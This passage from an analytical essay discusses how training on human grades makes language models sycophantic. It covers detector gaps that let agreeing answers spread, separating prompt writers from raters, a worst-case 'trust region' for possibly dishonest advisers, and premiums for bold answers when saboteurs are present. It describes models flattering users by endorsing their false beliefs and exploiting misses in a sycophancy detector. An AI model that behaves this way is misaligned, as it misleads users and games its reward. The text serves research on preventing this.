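Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement can also be hard to recognize. A user may imply a belief without stating it, and a model may endorse the belief softly or through what it leaves out. Even a few misses can matter, because training favors the answers that the detector misses. If the detector initially misses one in ten Jupiter answers, their share rises from 20 to 35 percent at β = 3, and the detector then misses more than half of them. The share would have stayed at 20 percent if the detector had caught them all, and would have reached 76 percent with no penalty.

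### Separating writers from raters

If Shapira and colleagues are right that models become more sycophantic when people grade replies to their own prompts, developers could reduce sycophancy by having someone else grade the replies. This is still a conjecture.

To see when it could work, suppose people who think the answer is Jupiter choose the Jupiter reply 90 percent of the time, while everyone else chooses it 20 percent of the time because it sounds more supportive. If the user who suggested Jupiter also grades the replies, the Jupiter reply's expected lead is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If other people grade them and only 30 percent think the answer is Jupiter, that reply wins 41 percent of the time and trails by about 0.36, so the reward model would favor the correct answer. But if 80 percent of the raters think the answer is Jupiter, that reply wins 76 percent of the time and still leads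 by about 1.15.

Separation should therefore help most with unusual errors and least with popular ones. It also does not remove the preference for supportive replies. Sharma and colleagues found that raters prefer replies matching the user's views, but it is unclear from this finding how much of that preference comes from raters who share the view.

An experiment could settle much of this by having the prompt's writer and an independent rater grade the same replies, then training a reward model on each set of grades. The independent rater would probably be worse at judging whether a reply met the writer's needs, especially for personal advice or creative work. A developer might reasonably use independent raters for factual claims and the prompts' writers for the rest.

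### Limiting the influence of extreme reports

A listener can also protect against a dishonest speaker by adjusting how much they believe. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers an adviser who reports honestly with a known probability α and otherwise may say anything. It looks for the listener's rule with the best worst-case outcome.

The best rule has a "trust region". The listener takes a report inside the region at face value and treats any report outside it as if it were at the region's edge. For a claim that is either true or false, the region is a range of probabilities around the prior. If α is one half or less, the range shrinks to the prior and the listener ignores the adviser.

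For example, suppose the prior is 50 percent, the listener wants to minimize squared error, and an honest adviser's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's conditions for this case gives

upper limit = [1 + α − √((1 − α)(1 + 2α))] / (2α),

and the lower limit is the same distance below 50 percent.

| Chance that the adviser is honest | Range that the listener takes at face value |
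|---|---|
| 50% or less | None; stay at 50% |
| 60% | 45–55% |
| 80% | 33–67% |
| 90% | 24–76% |
| 99% | 8–92% |

Even if the adviser is honest 90 percent of the time, the listener should treat a report of 100 percent as 76 percent, but should accept a report of 70 percent without a discount. A hostile adviser does the most damage by pushing the listener to an edge of the range, so reports from the middle come only from honest advisers.

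The rule changes if the listener has only two possible actions, because the listener should then either follow the advice completely or ignore it. Suppose acting gains 3 on average from the cases where an honest adviser would recommend it and loses 1 from the cases where an honest adviser would warn against it. Without advice, the listener should act, for an average gain of 2. If the adviser is honest with probability α and otherwise always recommends the wrong action, following the advice gains 3α − (1 − α) on average. This is better than acting without advice only if α is above 75 percent.

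An adviser who is usually dishonest can still be useful when a question has more than two possible answers. With four possible answers and sufficiently varied evidence, it can be enough for the adviser to be honest slightly more than a quarter of the time, because a hostile adviser then can't cancel out all the honest information.

The main difficulty in applying this to AI systems is that nobody knows α. Also, most exaggeration in the economic models comes from speakers who want to win rather than do the most harm, so a worst-case rule may discard a lot of good information. If the adviser is certain and correct, a listener who stops at 76 percent gives up accuracy for unnecessary protection. A reward model with the same limits would stop rewarding both exaggeration beyond them and justified certainty.

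### When to favor extreme answers

Limiting extreme reports and slightly rewarding them can each be right, depending on who gives the extreme answers. A small reward is another possible remedy for conformity, and a grader could apply it by, for instance, breaking near-ties in favor of the answer further from the prior.

If all speakers are honest but some have better information, a judge who cannot check the answers and has to choose one speaker's estimate has good reason to lean toward the bolder one. In the earlier example of able and less able speakers, an estimate of 1.5 was about 34 times as likely to come from an able speaker as from a less able one. A premium for bold answers can also offset raters' preference for familiar ones.

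Now suppose that 10 percent of the speakers are saboteurs who always report a number above 3 or below −3, and the rest are able and honest. An honest speaker gives such an extreme estimate less than one time in a thousand. A judge who sees one can be about 99 percent sure that it came from a saboteur, so a premium would almost always reward a saboteur.

A developer can check which situation is closer to the truth by asking questions with known answers and seeing whether the bolder of two answers is usually more accurate. The check needs to be repeated after training, because a premium for boldness gives every speaker a reason to be bolder, and boldness can then stop indicating good information even if it did before.
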